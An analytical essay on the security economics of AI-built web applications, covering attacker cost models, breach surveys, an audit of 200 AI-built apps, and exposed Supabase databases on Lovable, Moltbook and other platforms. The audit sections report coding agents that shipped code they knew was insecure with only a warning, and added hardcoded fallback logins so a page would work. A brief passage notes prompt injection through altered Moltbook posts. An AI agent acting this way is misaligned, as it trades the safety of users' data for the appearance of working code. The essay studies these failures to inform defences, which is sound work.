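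The cost of preparing an attack may matter even more for AI-built software. *Failure got cheap*, by lucavauda, summarises a May 2025 model by Carlini and colleagues, in which an attacker earns the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a fault and preparing to use it. If preparation costs 10,000 and each victim yields 50, only programs with more than 200 potential victims are worth attacking. At a cost of 100, three victims are enough. Software written for a handful of customers used to be safe because so few victims would not cover the cost of preparation. An application with a single deployment worth 50 would still not be worth attacking at the lower cost, unless an AI tool had put the same fault into several other applications.

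An attacker who can try only one deployment picks the weakest. If attempts cost almost nothing, attackers would try every deployment, so a

 careless builder's deployment would also stop drawing attacks away from the others. In the three-deployment example, the expected losses would then be 80, 50 and 50. Raising any one deployment's protection by 0.2 would reduce the total of 180 by 20, as under the total-effort rule, but the whole benefit would go to the builder who did the work. Security would become a private good among builders with no shared systems. The case for intervening would then rest on the harm to customers and strangers, which could be much larger than before.

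Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey as evidence of neglect. In that survey, 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (a second check besides the password), and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. In the newest edition, the British technology department's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026), these figures are 34%, 47% and 19%. Only two-factor authentication has clearly become more common, although 72% of businesses say that security is a high priority for their senior managers.

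The survey also suggests why so many businesses do little about security. Among those that had identified a breach or attack, the median estimate of what the most disruptive one cost them was £0, and only about one in twenty put the cost above £4,000. A firm that considers only its own losses has little reason to spend more. These estimates leave out what customers lost, and the survey excludes sole traders, so it misses the freelancers who may be building applications alone.

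If attackers simply chose the weakest, the smallest firms should suffer most. The survey shows the opposite.

| Business size | Trained staff in the past year | Identified a breach or attack | Victim of a cyber crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro (1–9 employees) | 14% | 42% | 17% |
| Small (10–49) | 33% | 46% | 24% |
| Medium (50–249) | 54% | 65% | 41% |
| Large (250 or more) | 84% | 69% | 48% |

This pattern is more consistent with attackers choosing the most lucrative targets than the least protected ones. The evidence isn't decisive, because larger firms have more employees who might receive a fraudulent email and are probably better at noticing attacks. Most of the incidents also involve fraudulent email, a scalable attack that reaches everyone. Still, the weakest-target rule poorly describes attacks on British businesses as a whole, though it may hold within a group of similar targets,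 such as thousands of small applications on one platform.

The weakest-link rule can fit very well within a single organisation. Murphy and Stone's main example is the American credit agency Equifax, which had a security department and regular audits. On 6 March 2017, the maintainers of an open-source component that Equifax used announced a serious vulnerability. Equifax patched its systems within days but missed one old web application. Attackers began exploiting that application on 13 May, went unnoticed for 76 days, and copied records on about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of systems, either of which might have caught the forgotten application. Equifax could have strengthened its weakest link at modest cost, but most of the people whose records it held could do nothing to protect them.

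### When waiting for an attack is rational

Equifax ignored a warning, but other defenders may leave faults open deliberately. In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore consider one defender who faces many routes of attack and can pay to block each of them. The weakest link here is the easiest route rather than a person, and the defender doesn't know beforehand which route that is. Attackers use the easiest open route, the defender sees what happened and blocks it, and the attackers move on to the next.

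Suppose an application has ten possible faults, each costing 10 to fix, and each breach costs the builder 20. Only three of the faults are easy enough to be worth an attacker's time, but the builder can't tell which. Fixing all ten in advance costs 100. Waiting for three breaches and fixing each fault afterwards costs 90, so waiting is the better choice. The breaches show the builder which faults matter. If the builder knew this in advance, fixing those three would cost only 30, so a reliable test that ranked the faults would be worth up to 60.

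If attacks become cheap enough for attackers to exploit a fourth fault, the cost of waiting rises to 120 and the builder should fix everything at the start. A fall in attack costs can therefore make some builders more careful, provided they notice it.

The builder's calculation also leaves out everyone else's losses. If each breach costs customers another 40, waiting for three breaches costs 210 in total, more than twice the cost of fixing everything, yet the builder would still wait. Waiting also works only if the builder has time to make repairs between attacks, which is less certain if AI speeds attackers up.

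### What the 2026 figures show

Verizon's report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches up to late 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting a software vulnerability in 31% of them and by using stolen or abused credentials, previously the most common route, in 13%. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that the researchers blame this change more on slow patching than on AI, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for vulnerabilities.

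Patching figures support Murphy and Stone's account of trailing-edge organisations. The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. Organisations fully fixed 26% of these in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation also had 50% more of them to fix. Defenders were falling behind before the newest models arrived, but these figures aren't evidence that attacks had become cheaper.

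The median attacker in Verizon's data sought AI help with 15 documented techniques, and some sought help with 40 or 50. Most of the malicious software they developed with AI used well-known methods, and less than 2.5% of the cases involved methods with at most one known earlier example. So far, AI seems to have helped attackers do familiar things with less work, which is enough to threaten a firm that hasn't installed last year's patches. This is better evidence that AI lowers the cost of attacks than that it creates new kinds of attack. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that some of these results came from Anthropic. An AI developer is well placed to see what people ask its models to do, but it has less information about what the attacks earned or which victims the attackers would have ignored without AI.

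The British survey, which ran from August to December 2025, doesn't suggest that attackers were already reaching many more poorly protected firms. The share of businesses that identified a breach or attack was 43%, the same as a year before. Ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, affected 1% of businesses, down from 3%. However, some interviewees thought fraudulent email had become easier to produce and more frequent. Businesses also miss some attacks, and those with the weakest security may miss the most, so the survey can't rule out a modest increase.

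Both sets of figures end too early to settle the question. Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability exploitation now primary origin of data breaches* notes that Verizon had largely compiled its report before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that caused alarm across the security industry. The 2025 figures are best read as a baseline for how exposed firms were just before vulnerabilities likely became much easier to find and exploit.

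Breaches involving a third party, such as a supplier of software or services, rose by 60% in Verizon's data and now make up 48% of the total. This bears directly on the weakest-link rule, because it means a firm's safety often depends on somebody else's care as well as its own. The third parties in the data were slow to fix weaknesses. Only 23% had fully fixed missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts, and weak passwords and wrongly set permissions took almost eight months to fix in half of all cases.

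Of the evidence on AI's effects, the evidence on the speed of attacks is the most worrying and the least precise. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon's announcement of its report, describes AI as speeding up attacks "from months to hours". The phrase doesn't show how often attackers need only hours, but older attacks show how much would change if this became normal. WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked files on hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, struck two months after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it. The attack on Equifax came 68 days after the vulnerability became public. An organisation that patched everything in 43 days, the median Verizon reports, would have been safe from both attacks but unprotected against one that came within hours of the vulnerability becoming public.

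Few builders of AI-built software could respond that fast. A platform that hosts their applications can repair the parts it runs itself without waiting for the builders. Repairing the AI-written code in each application is harder, because an overnight change to thousands of different programs may break some of them.

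## An audit of 200 AI-built applications in public use

Attackers have less work to do when many deployments have faults, and even less when the faults are the same. Deng and colleagues measured how common faults are in publicly accessible AI-built applications and how often the same ones recur.

### Finding the applications and confirming the vulnerabilities

AI-built applications carry no label, so Deng and colleagues searched GitHub for the settings folder that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, adds to a project and for a tag naming Lovable, another AI tool, as a page's author. They found 74,800 repositories (folders that hold a program's code and its history). They dropped tutorials, very large projects, and projects with almost no documentation, fewer than 500 lines of code or fewer than ten commits (saved sets of changes), which left 38,078. They then kept a repository only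 if an AI agent had made the first commit, at least 90% of all commits and at least 90% of the changes to the code.

The median application among the 9,041 that passed had 8,254 lines of code and just over eight days between its first and last commits. The researchers drew 200 at random from the 984 web applications with a working public deployment.

Two AI agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, audited each application twice with different security instructions. They produced 11,150 reports, many of them describing the same problem. Merging the duplicates and removing problems that AI hadn't introduced left 2,125 candidates. Another agent then checked whether a visitor's input could reach the suspect code and tried a harmless version of the attack on the live site, which cut the number to 1,287. Two of the researchers then examined each candidate independently and kept the 1,186 that both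 judged exploitable.

Counting straight from the AI auditors' merged reports, without checking them, would have given a total almost 80% higher. The method also seems to have missed little. Two outside security researchers audited 20 applications without seeing the results and found nothing new. The method also found 95.7% of the known vulnerabilities in Juice Shop, a practice application.

The automated audits took 128 hours of computing time, or less than 40 minutes per application. A platform could run audits like these on many of its deployments, but it would struggle to supply two experts to check every result.

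### What the audit found

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and those applications had a median of six. The researchers put 65.77% of the vulnerabilities in the two most serious grades, critical (18.47%) and high (47.30%).

Broken access control, which lets people see or change records they shouldn't, was the most common category of vulnerability. It accounted for 28.6% of the vulnerabilities and affected 64% of the applications. Injection, where the program treats a user's text as instructions, affected 54%. Authentication failures, where the program doesn't properly check who a user is, affected 51.5%. Together, these three categories made up 60% of the vulnerabilities.

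Small applications had fewer vulnerabilities but weren't safe. Those with up to 5,000 lines of code averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities each, compared with 12.4 for those above 20,000 lines, but the small ones had almost four times as many per thousand lines.

Two of the researchers read the code, its comments and its history to find out how the vulnerabilities arose. They identified eight recurring failures and grouped them into three classes.

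Memory defects, in which the agent loses track of a security requirement as the project grows, caused 13.5% of the vulnerabilities. In one application, an agent added a key check to a new part of the program but left 11 older entry points without it. In another, the login code contained a note to add password verification later, but nobody added it, so an email address was enough to log in.

Objective defects, at 23.1%, occur when the agent puts a working result ahead of a safe one. One application kept secret access tokens in the user's browser in a form that anyone could decode, with a comment saying this was for a demo. When another application's login service produced an error, the agent worked around it by adding a second login with a fixed password written into the code.

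Knowledge defects caused the remaining 63.4%. In these cases, neither the agent nor the builder recognised what the application needed. Deng and colleagues attribute 658 vulnerabilities, or 55.5% of the total, to one failure in this class, which they call "hidden security rules". These are rules that safe software must follow but the builder's request doesn't mention, such as scrambling stored passwords or checking on the server whether a user may open a record. A builder who only tries out the features won't notice that an application breaks these rules, because it looks the same as a safe one.

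The researchers had the code but generally not the conversations that produced it, so some failures they attributed to an unstated rule may have come from a bad instruction they couldn't see. They found only nine vulnerabilities caused by insecure instructions, and say the number is low because they could count only instructions preserved in the repository.

### Replaying the mistakes

Deng and colleagues next tested what might have prevented these vulnerabilities. They chose 70 of them, restored each application to its state before the mistake, and asked an agent for the same feature again. They did this three times under each of eight configurations, for 1,680 runs. The baseline configuration used the middle of three OpenAI models and a short request like one a non-expert would type, and each of the others changed one thing.

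| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the vulnerability returned |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Request asks for production-ready code | 11.0% |
| Agent has security-hardening instructions | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Strongest model | 26.2% |
| Weakest model | 39.5% |
| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

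Switching from the weakest model to the middle one helped about as much as the hardening instructions did. The strongest model did no better than the middle one, with the vulnerability returning in 55 of its 210 runs, compared with 54 for the middle model. Results also varied by chance, as the three identical attempts did not all have the same outcome in 22% of the combinations of vulnerability and configuration.

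The experiment's sample gave rare failures more weight than they had in the audit, but reweighting its seven failures by their frequency in the audit changes the results little. The baseline rate becomes 25.3%, the hardened agent's 10.6% and the production-ready request's 8.5%. A more serious limitation is that the experiment counted only the return of the original vulnerability. An agent that avoided it could have introduced a different one in the same run.

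In 90 of the 434 runs where the vulnerability returned (20.7%), the agent recognised the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix. If agents had fixed every risk they recognised, the return rate across all runs would have fallen from 25.8% to 20.5%. That would be an easy gain, but in most failures the agent gave no sign of knowing anything was wrong.

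### Who uses a safeguard that is optional

The two best safeguards were a few words in the request and a reusable file of instructions, both of which take very little effort. But builders have to know about them, and those who do would probably have taken some care anyway.

Suppose one builder in five asks for production-ready code. At the rates in the replay experiment, the average return rate falls from 25.7% to 22.8%, but the other four builders' rate stays at 25.7%. If all five share a network and the weakest-link rule applies, that one request doesn't make the group safer. If the platform instead gives every agent the hardening instructions by default, the rate falls to 11.9% for all five, so the weakest link improves as well as the average.

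The right default may require little information about the application. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code build six web applications twice, once from a plain description and once with a list of security requirements added. The list was the same for all six, so a platform could attach it to every request automatically. The plain versions had 51 confirmed weaknesses, 13 of them critical or high. The versions built with the list had 24, none of them critical or high. The experiment was small, with one run per version and one person judging the findings, but its result is consistent with the replay.

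Detailed technical instructions are harder to fit into Varian's model, which assumes that more effort always brings more security. Writing a long specification takes more effort than typing a sentence, yet the vulnerability returned in 45.7% of the runs with detailed instructions. Deng and colleagues' reading of the agents' working records suggests that the agents followed the specification literally and used less of their own judgement. Urging inexperienced builders to give their agents more technical direction could therefore make their applications less secure.

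Even a good default would leave most applications with at least one vulnerability. Asking for production-ready code prevented about 57% of the returns seen at baseline. If it prevented each vulnerability independently at that rate, an application that would otherwise have six would still have at least one 96.5% of the time. The remaining vulnerabilities might be less serious, but an attacker may need only one.

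The problem grows when applications are connected. If 9% of applications are clean and their faults are independent, all three applications would be clean in only 0.07% of connected groups of three. For half of the groups to be entirely clean, 79% of applications would have to be clean. Faults are probably not independent when the same agent built all three applications, because its good or bad coding practices would affect them all. But even if clean applications always occurred together, only 9% of groups would be entirely clean.

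Hardening instructions and careful requests also depend on the model to apply them. Jha and colleagues found that most proposed defences for vibe coding have the same dependence, and that most address one threat at a time. A platform could add a check that doesn't depend on the model's judgement, such as refusing to publish an application while any page showing personal records works without a login. Deng and colleagues similarly recommend blocking completion until somebody resolves the risks that the agent has already recognised.

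### Whether people write safer code

The audit had no matched sample of applications written by people, so the 91% figure can't show that AI does worse. Deng and colleagues print their results beside industry figures from OWASP, a non-profit that tracks weaknesses in web applications. OWASP reports broken access control in 3.74% of applications, while the audit found it in 64%. Deng and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly, because the two datasets differ in scope and in how testers looked for faults.

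The sample also contains only open-source code on GitHub, and a business may take more care with private software that it depends on. The audit used Claude Code, which had also built some of the applications, but the main results were similar for those built with Lovable. The researchers showed that a stranger could exploit the vulnerabilities, but they did not establish whether any breaches had occurred or how many strangers had tried.

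Other studies from 2026 do compare AI-written code with human-written code, and some favour AI. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" to find AI-written code in real projects. They matched it with code written in the same projects before the first recorded use of AI. An automated checker raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost equal, at 0.514 and 0.52.

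About half of the alerts in each group concerned unused or ineffective code, so the lower total is weak evidence about security. The high-risk figures are better evidence and suggest that AI code can be as safe as human code once it is part of a real project. But developers had chosen this code and may have edited it before keeping it, which Mao and colleagues suggest as one reason for the small differences. The results are therefore a poor guide to vibe coding, where nobody selects or edits the code in this way.

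Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared human code with AI code that no person had edited. They took 787,562 functions (small units of a program) written by people and had AI models write a new version of each from its description. In Python and Java, the AI versions had more security problems, and the problems were more severe. In C, where programmers manage the computer's memory themselves, the human code had more high-severity memory faults.

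Different methods of checking the same programs can give different results about their safety. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, compared human and AI solutions to 851 programming-contest problems in C++. Tools that read the code without running it found no sign that the AI solutions were less safe. When the researchers ran the programs with error detectors on, 9.3% of the AI solutions broke a safety rule, compared with 2.6% of the human ones. A third method, which searches mathematically for inputs that would cause an error, gave slightly better results for the AI solutions. The AI solutions came from older models with freely available weights, so the size of the gap may not apply to current systems.

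Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, using 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. For each task, they removed the vulnerable part of a project and asked an agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether the old attack still succeeded. The six agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on 25.1%.

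Every task behind that low figure comes from a project whose own code contained the vulnerability, so the original code would score zero, and Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases. The figure therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of AI-written code is vulnerable, or that people would do better. Results were better on CWEval, an older set of 119 much smaller tasks. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) gave four freely available models a plain request for each task, and 29.2% of the working programs failed the security tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote working, secure code 92.1% of the time with help from a system that looked up likely weaknesses and tested the code.

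The harder benchmark better shows which mistakes recent models still make. Agents avoided memory faults in about a third of attempts, but withheld private information in under 1% when the task description hadn't identified it as private. Adding one sentence asking for secure code raised the overall success rate of three models by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points and that of a fourth by 1.1, but it barely helped with private information. These results fit the audit's finding about hidden security rules. The agents handle precautions that are part of good programming better than those that depend on who will use the application and what those users should be allowed to see.

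Together, the studies suggest that unreviewed AI code often lacks protections that nobody asked the AI to include, but they don't support the general claim that AI writes less secure code than people do. A professional team might have added the missing protections during review. A salesperson building alone would have no review process, and without AI might never have published an application at all.

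### Custom software and repeated mistakes

AI could also make software safer by making it more varied. The security technologist Bruce Schneier describes "instant software" in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security, April 2026) as programs that AI writes on request for one person or organisation, who may delete them soon afterwards. Outsiders usually can't get a copy to study, and any vulnerability disappears when the program is deleted. Schneier counts diversity as an advantage for defenders because an attacker who finds a fault in a mass-market product can use it against every customer, and more varied code should make that harder.

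He cautions that AI-written programs are generally full of vulnerabilities today, that many will stay in use for a long time, and that some will end up in shared libraries where attackers can read them. The argument also depends on the programs differing in their mistakes as well as their wording, and several studies suggest that they often make the same mistakes.

*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues, 2026) analysed about a thousand programs from six models. Each model tended to repeat its own faults, even when the researchers reworded the request or asked for a different kind of application. Knowing which model built an application therefore let them predict some of its hidden faults at rates well above chance. The faults were mostly warnings from automated scanners that had not been shown to be exploitable, so the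 study is better evidence that models repeat faults than that those faults are dangerous.

Different models also make some of the same mistakes. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini for the same three office scripts and found 17 types of vulnerability, nine of which appeared in code from all three models. This is weak evidence on its own, because the study covered only nine scripts and used an AI reviewer limited to five findings per script.

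*Last Secure Code Benchmark* allows a stronger test of whether agents fail independently. All six agents failed on 252 of its 450 tasks, and all six succeeded on 19. If they had failed independently at their actual rates, all six would have failed on about 107 tasks, and there would almost certainly have been none on which all six succeeded. Each task tests for a particular vulnerability, so agents that produced working code but still failed the same task had usually left the same vulnerability. However, on 62 tasks exactly one agent succeeded, so a second model reviewing the first one's work would catch some of its mistakes.

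Schneier's argument works best for attacks that depend on the details of one program, such as the exact place where it mishandles memory. It works less well for a missing login check, which an attacker can look for in the same way on thousands of sites without seeing any of their code. Access control and authentication failures made up 43% of the vulnerabilities in the audit, so variety gives little protection against many of them.

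Repeated mistakes also let attackers regain some of the economies of scale they would otherwise lose when software is custom-built. The attack in the earlier example needs more than 200 victims to be worth preparing. If Lovable's users do publish roughly 136,000 applications a week, a mistake in just 0.15% of them would supply about 200 victims in the first week.

The same repetition helps whoever maintains the model or the agent's instructions, because one correction can prevent a mistake in every application built afterwards, though not in those already online.

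## Open databases on app-building platforms

Many AI-built applications store their data with a handful of database hosts, so one unsafe setting can cause broken access control in thousands of applications at once. Broken access control was the most common kind of vulnerability in the audit by Deng and colleagues.

### Why an application works without the check

In a traditional web application, the database accepts requests only from a server that the owner controls. The server works out what each visitor may see and fetches only that. Albergotti (2025), in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*, compares this to delivering people's mail to their houses rather than letting everyone into the post office and trying to stop them from taking other people's letters.

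Lovable's applications worked in the second way, running mostly in the visitor's browser and sending requests straight to a Supabase database. Each request carried a key that anyone could find in the page's code. Supabase intends this key to be public, because it is only supposed to identify the project. The protection comes from row-level security (RLS), a set of rules that the database applies to each row of a table before returning or changing it.

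Suppose a bookkeeper builds an application where clients log in to see their invoices. When client 17 opens the page, the browser requests client 17's invoices. A row-level security (RLS) rule could let the database return an invoice only if its client number matches the person logged in, so even a request for every invoice would return only client 17's. Without any rule, that request would return every client's invoices, even to a stranger. The page requests only the logged-in client's invoices, so it looks the same to client 17, and to the bookkeeper testing it, whether or not the rule exists.

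The opposite mistake, turning RLS on without writing a rule, is easy to notice because the database returns nothing and the page stays empty. A builder, or an agent that works until the page looks right, will therefore fix protection that is too strict, but nothing on the page prompts them to add protection that is missing. Supabase's documentation mentions developers who switch RLS off while prototyping and others who forget to switch it on.

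### Lovable's showcased sites

On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's rival Replit, found that a site built with Lovable exposed the email addresses of about 500 users to strangers. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) explains that he and a colleague then wrote a program to check 1,645 sites from Lovable's showcase. By the next day it had found 303 places across 170 sites where databases accepted requests from strangers.

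The fault is listed as CVE-2025-48757 in a shared catalogue of vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Palmer found open databases on 10.3% of the sites he scanned, though the entry's phrase "arbitrary database tables of generated sites" could be taken to mean every site. His program checked only home pages, so it probably missed some open databases, and the showcase sites he scanned may have been safer than the rest.

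Palmer reported the problem to Lovable on 21 March, and Lovable confirmed receipt three days later. On 14 April another engineer published the same discovery. By Albergotti's account, that engineer took 47 minutes to extract records of debts, home addresses and secret keys from several sites. Lovable added a security scan on 24 April, but according to Palmer, it checked only whether a table had any rule, not whether the rule worked. When Palmer went back to the first site in late May, strangers could still read its records and could add one marked as paid without paying.

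Lovable had told users in April that their sites were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", though it suggested a human review for sensitive data. After Palmer published, it conceded that its security still fell short of its goals. It also disputes the catalogue entry on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data, according to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*.

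The people listed in the databases had the most to lose, but the builders were at risk too, because a stranger could use some of the leaked keys to run up bills in their names. Opening one site's database gave no access to another's, so security was close to a private good among the 1,645 builders. The weakest-target rule doesn't fit either, because a program could check every site in about a day, so an open database didn't draw attackers away from the others.

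The weakest-link rule does apply to a person who uses several such sites. If 10.3% of sites are open and they fail independently, someone who has given the same phone number to ten of them has a 66% chance that at least one is open. If 1% of sites were open, the chance would be about 10%. No single builder could lower the rate that far. Lovable could, because its agent set up the tables and every builder used its publishing button. Supabase could too, by changing the default settings for new tables.

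### Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and message each other. Its founder said publicly that he wrote none of its code. On 31 January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change its entire Supabase database because row-level security (RLS) was missing. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* says they found this within minutes.

Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders could get API keys for 1.5 million agents on Moltbook and more than 35,000 email addresses. Both figures come from Wiz. Each key was a Moltbook access token that let its holder act as one agent on the platform. The agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Wiz's headline gives 35,000 email addresses, but its text describes one table of more than 17,000 owners and another of 29,631 people waiting for a new product, or about 46,600 in all. The headline figure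 may be lower because the two lists overlap or because some owners had no address on record.

Moltbook's team closed the first tables within two hours of Wiz's first message and the last after just over three hours. The repairs took four rounds because Wiz's researchers kept finding more that was open.

Most of the harm would have been limited to Moltbook, where a stranger could have hijacked any account. The private messages were more dangerous because some of the 4,060 conversations contained keys to OpenAI accounts, which a thief could use elsewhere at the owners' expense. Strangers could also rewrite posts that thousands of agents read. Agents sometimes obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in text (prompt injection), so one altered post might have led agents to misuse other services their owners had connected. Wiz showed that outsiders could alter posts but did not show that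 anyone had used this to attack agents.

For the owner of an OpenAI account, security follows the weakest-link rule because a key is only as safe as the least secure place that holds a copy. Owners of Moltbook accounts, by contrast, all depended on one database that only the founder could protect, so being careful would not have helped them. Wiz traced the exposure to a single setting, which the founder could easily have changed if he had known about it. Supabase or the maker of his AI tool could have protected every similar application by making the safer setting the default.

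### RedAccess's survey

In May 2026, Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* reported a survey in which the Israeli security company RedAccess found 380,000 publicly accessible assets built with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. Axios said about 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data, but that figure is too high. According to WIRED's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data*, 5,000 applications had almost no login protection, and close to 2,000 of those seemed to reveal private data. The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026), which introduces RedAccess's own report, likewise says that roughly 5,000 looked corporate and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data. Those 2,000 are about 0.5% of the 380,000 assets, many of which may have been public on purpose.

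The figure of 2,000 is uncertain. WIRED could not confirm that the data it saw was real, and Wix, which owns Base44, said that two of the examples looked like test sites or contained AI-generated data. But RedAccess says that the apparent owners of a few dozen applications confirmed the exposure. RedAccess also counted only applications at the platforms' own web addresses, so it missed any on domains that builders had bought.

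The fault was simpler than the one at Moltbook. Many of these applications had no login, and others let people sign in with any email address. Row-level security (RLS) would not protect records that the application was built to show to every visitor.

Three of the four companies replied, all complaining that RedAccess had given them too little time or information. Lovable told WIRED that "how an app is configured is ultimately the creator's responsibility". Wix said that users had to act deliberately to expose a Base44 application, but the researchers told Axios that some of the tools made applications public by default. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that "Public apps being accessible on the internet is expected behavior" and that users could make them private with one click. A year earlier, when the fault was in Lovable, Masad had told Albergotti that a tool that makes publishing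 easy should also make it hard to expose sensitive data by accident.

Axios itself checked several of the exposed applications, including one with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information. RedAccess also reported finding conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children. Such exposures harm patients, customers and employers, who may not know that the application exists. The weakest-link rule fits well within a company, since one careless employee with a copy of a client list can expose it. It does not fit unrelated companies, which are not connected in this way. The employee could prevent the exposure with a click, but would first have to recognise the risk. The platform could prevent it by making every application private by default.

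Newer platforms have had the same problem. In November 2026, the security firm Claroc found 35,578 live applications made with Grok's Build mode that people could open without signing in, as Popular AI reported in *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (2026). Many were harmless, but one contained an intensive care patient's clinical briefing.

### What the platforms changed

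Lovable made all new projects private by default in November 2025, six months after it stopped enterprise customers from creating public ones. The setting controls who can see a project's code and the builder's conversation with the AI, but not who can visit the published application.

The default still mattered when Lovable itself made a mistake. According to Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026), a faulty change to its systems let any user with a link read the code and conversations of public projects from 3 February to 20 April 2026. Outside researchers reported the problem from 22 February onwards, but the contractor that handled such reports closed them because Lovable's outdated instructions described the access as intended. Private projects were unaffected. One change by a platform can protect or expose thousands of builders, and a safe default limits the damage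 when the platform makes a mistake.

Lovable's scans have improved since 2025, when they checked only whether a database rule existed. In June 2026 the company introduced an automatic scan before publication that looks for missing or faulty database rules and takes 10 to 15 seconds, replacing a check that had delayed builders for minutes (Lovable, 2026). A deeper scan, which reads the application's code, takes two to four minutes and remains optional for most users.

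A builder who sees a critical warning can usually publish anyway. According to Lovable's documentation, administrators can block publication until critical problems are resolved, but this setting is on by default only in new enterprise workspaces. The people least able to judge a warning, such as a salesperson building alone, are therefore usually free to ignore it.

Supabase made a more basic change. Until 2026, a new table in the standard part of a database was reachable from the internet as soon as someone created it. Supabase's *Breaking Change* (2026) explains that this was convenient when a person reviewed each change and switched on RLS. Under the new default, nobody can reach a table from outside until the builder or agent grants access. Supabase scheduled this for all new projects from 30 May and existing ones from 30 October.

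Forgetting a step now makes the application fail visibly instead of silently leaking data. But granting access and switching on RLS are still separate steps. The error message includes the command that grants the missing access, and an agent trying to get the page working may run it without adding any rules. In the audit, agents sometimes handled errors this way. The change applies only to new tables, so tables that were already open need a separate fix.

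There is little evidence of how much any of this has helped. The only measured effect in Lovable's June announcement is a drop of about 20% in ignored warnings, due to a feature that remembers a builder's earlier decisions. The announcement includes no count of open databases. Palmer's 10.3% and RedAccess's 0.5% aren't comparable, because Palmer and RedAccess measured different faults in different groups of sites.

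Better measurements would not be hard to make. A second scan of 1,645 showcased sites would probably detect a fall from 10.3% to 7%. Supabase's timetable allows a cleaner test, because projects created just before and just after 30 May should differ in little except their default. Comparing the share of projects with open tables in each group would show whether agents leave the new protection in place or grant access to everyone.

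Individual cases show that scanning has not been enough. In February 2026, Taimur Khan, a technology entrepreneur, found 16 vulnerabilities in an educational application that Lovable had featured on its site. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that the application exposed 18,697 user records and that its login check was backwards, blocking registered users and giving strangers full access. According to TechRadar, Lovable replied that every project came with a free security scan before publication.

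### How much responsibility platforms should bear

When a platform can detect a fault automatically, it is the least-cost avoider. At the earlier estimate of 136,000 new applications a week on Lovable, scanning each for 15 seconds would take about 570 hours of computing time. If the builder of each application spent just an hour learning about RLS, that would take 136,000 hours of people's time, and some would still get it wrong.

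The argument is weaker for faults that depend on what the application is for. A scanner can detect that a table has no access rules, but only the builder knows whether strangers should be able to read it, as they might if it lists a restaurant's opening hours. A sensible division would make the platform responsible for missing checks and for asking the builder clearly who should have access, and the builder responsible for the answer.

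Albergotti proposes a different boundary. Platforms would run applications in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the harm they can do, and builders who took an application outside it to start a business would accept the consequences. This would make responsibility clear, whatever the courts decide about damages, but applications inside the sandbox could do less. The sandbox also would not protect customers of the businesses that left it.

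False alarms are the most direct drawback of stricter checks. Supabase reports in *Improved Security Controls and A New Home for Security* that users complained of warnings that didn't apply to them. A missing RLS rule, for example, may be harmless if only the owner's server can reach the database. Supabase responded by letting users switch off individual warnings, but this also lets them switch off warnings they need.

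The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on how common the fault is. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of real faults and wrongly flags 2% of everything else.

| What the scanner looks for | Checked | Real problems | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open databases, at Palmer's rate | 1,645 | 170 | 153 | 30 | 84% |
| Sensitive data on public pages, at RedAccess's rate | 380,000 | 2,000 | 1,800 | 7,560 | 19% |

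Blocking publication is reasonable in the first case. In the second, it would stop about four harmless pages for every one that exposed something, so a question such as "Should strangers be able to see this?" would be a better response than a block. (RedAccess looked closely only at applications that seemed corporate, so sensitive data may be more common than 0.5% and the second scanner somewhat more accurate than the table suggests.)

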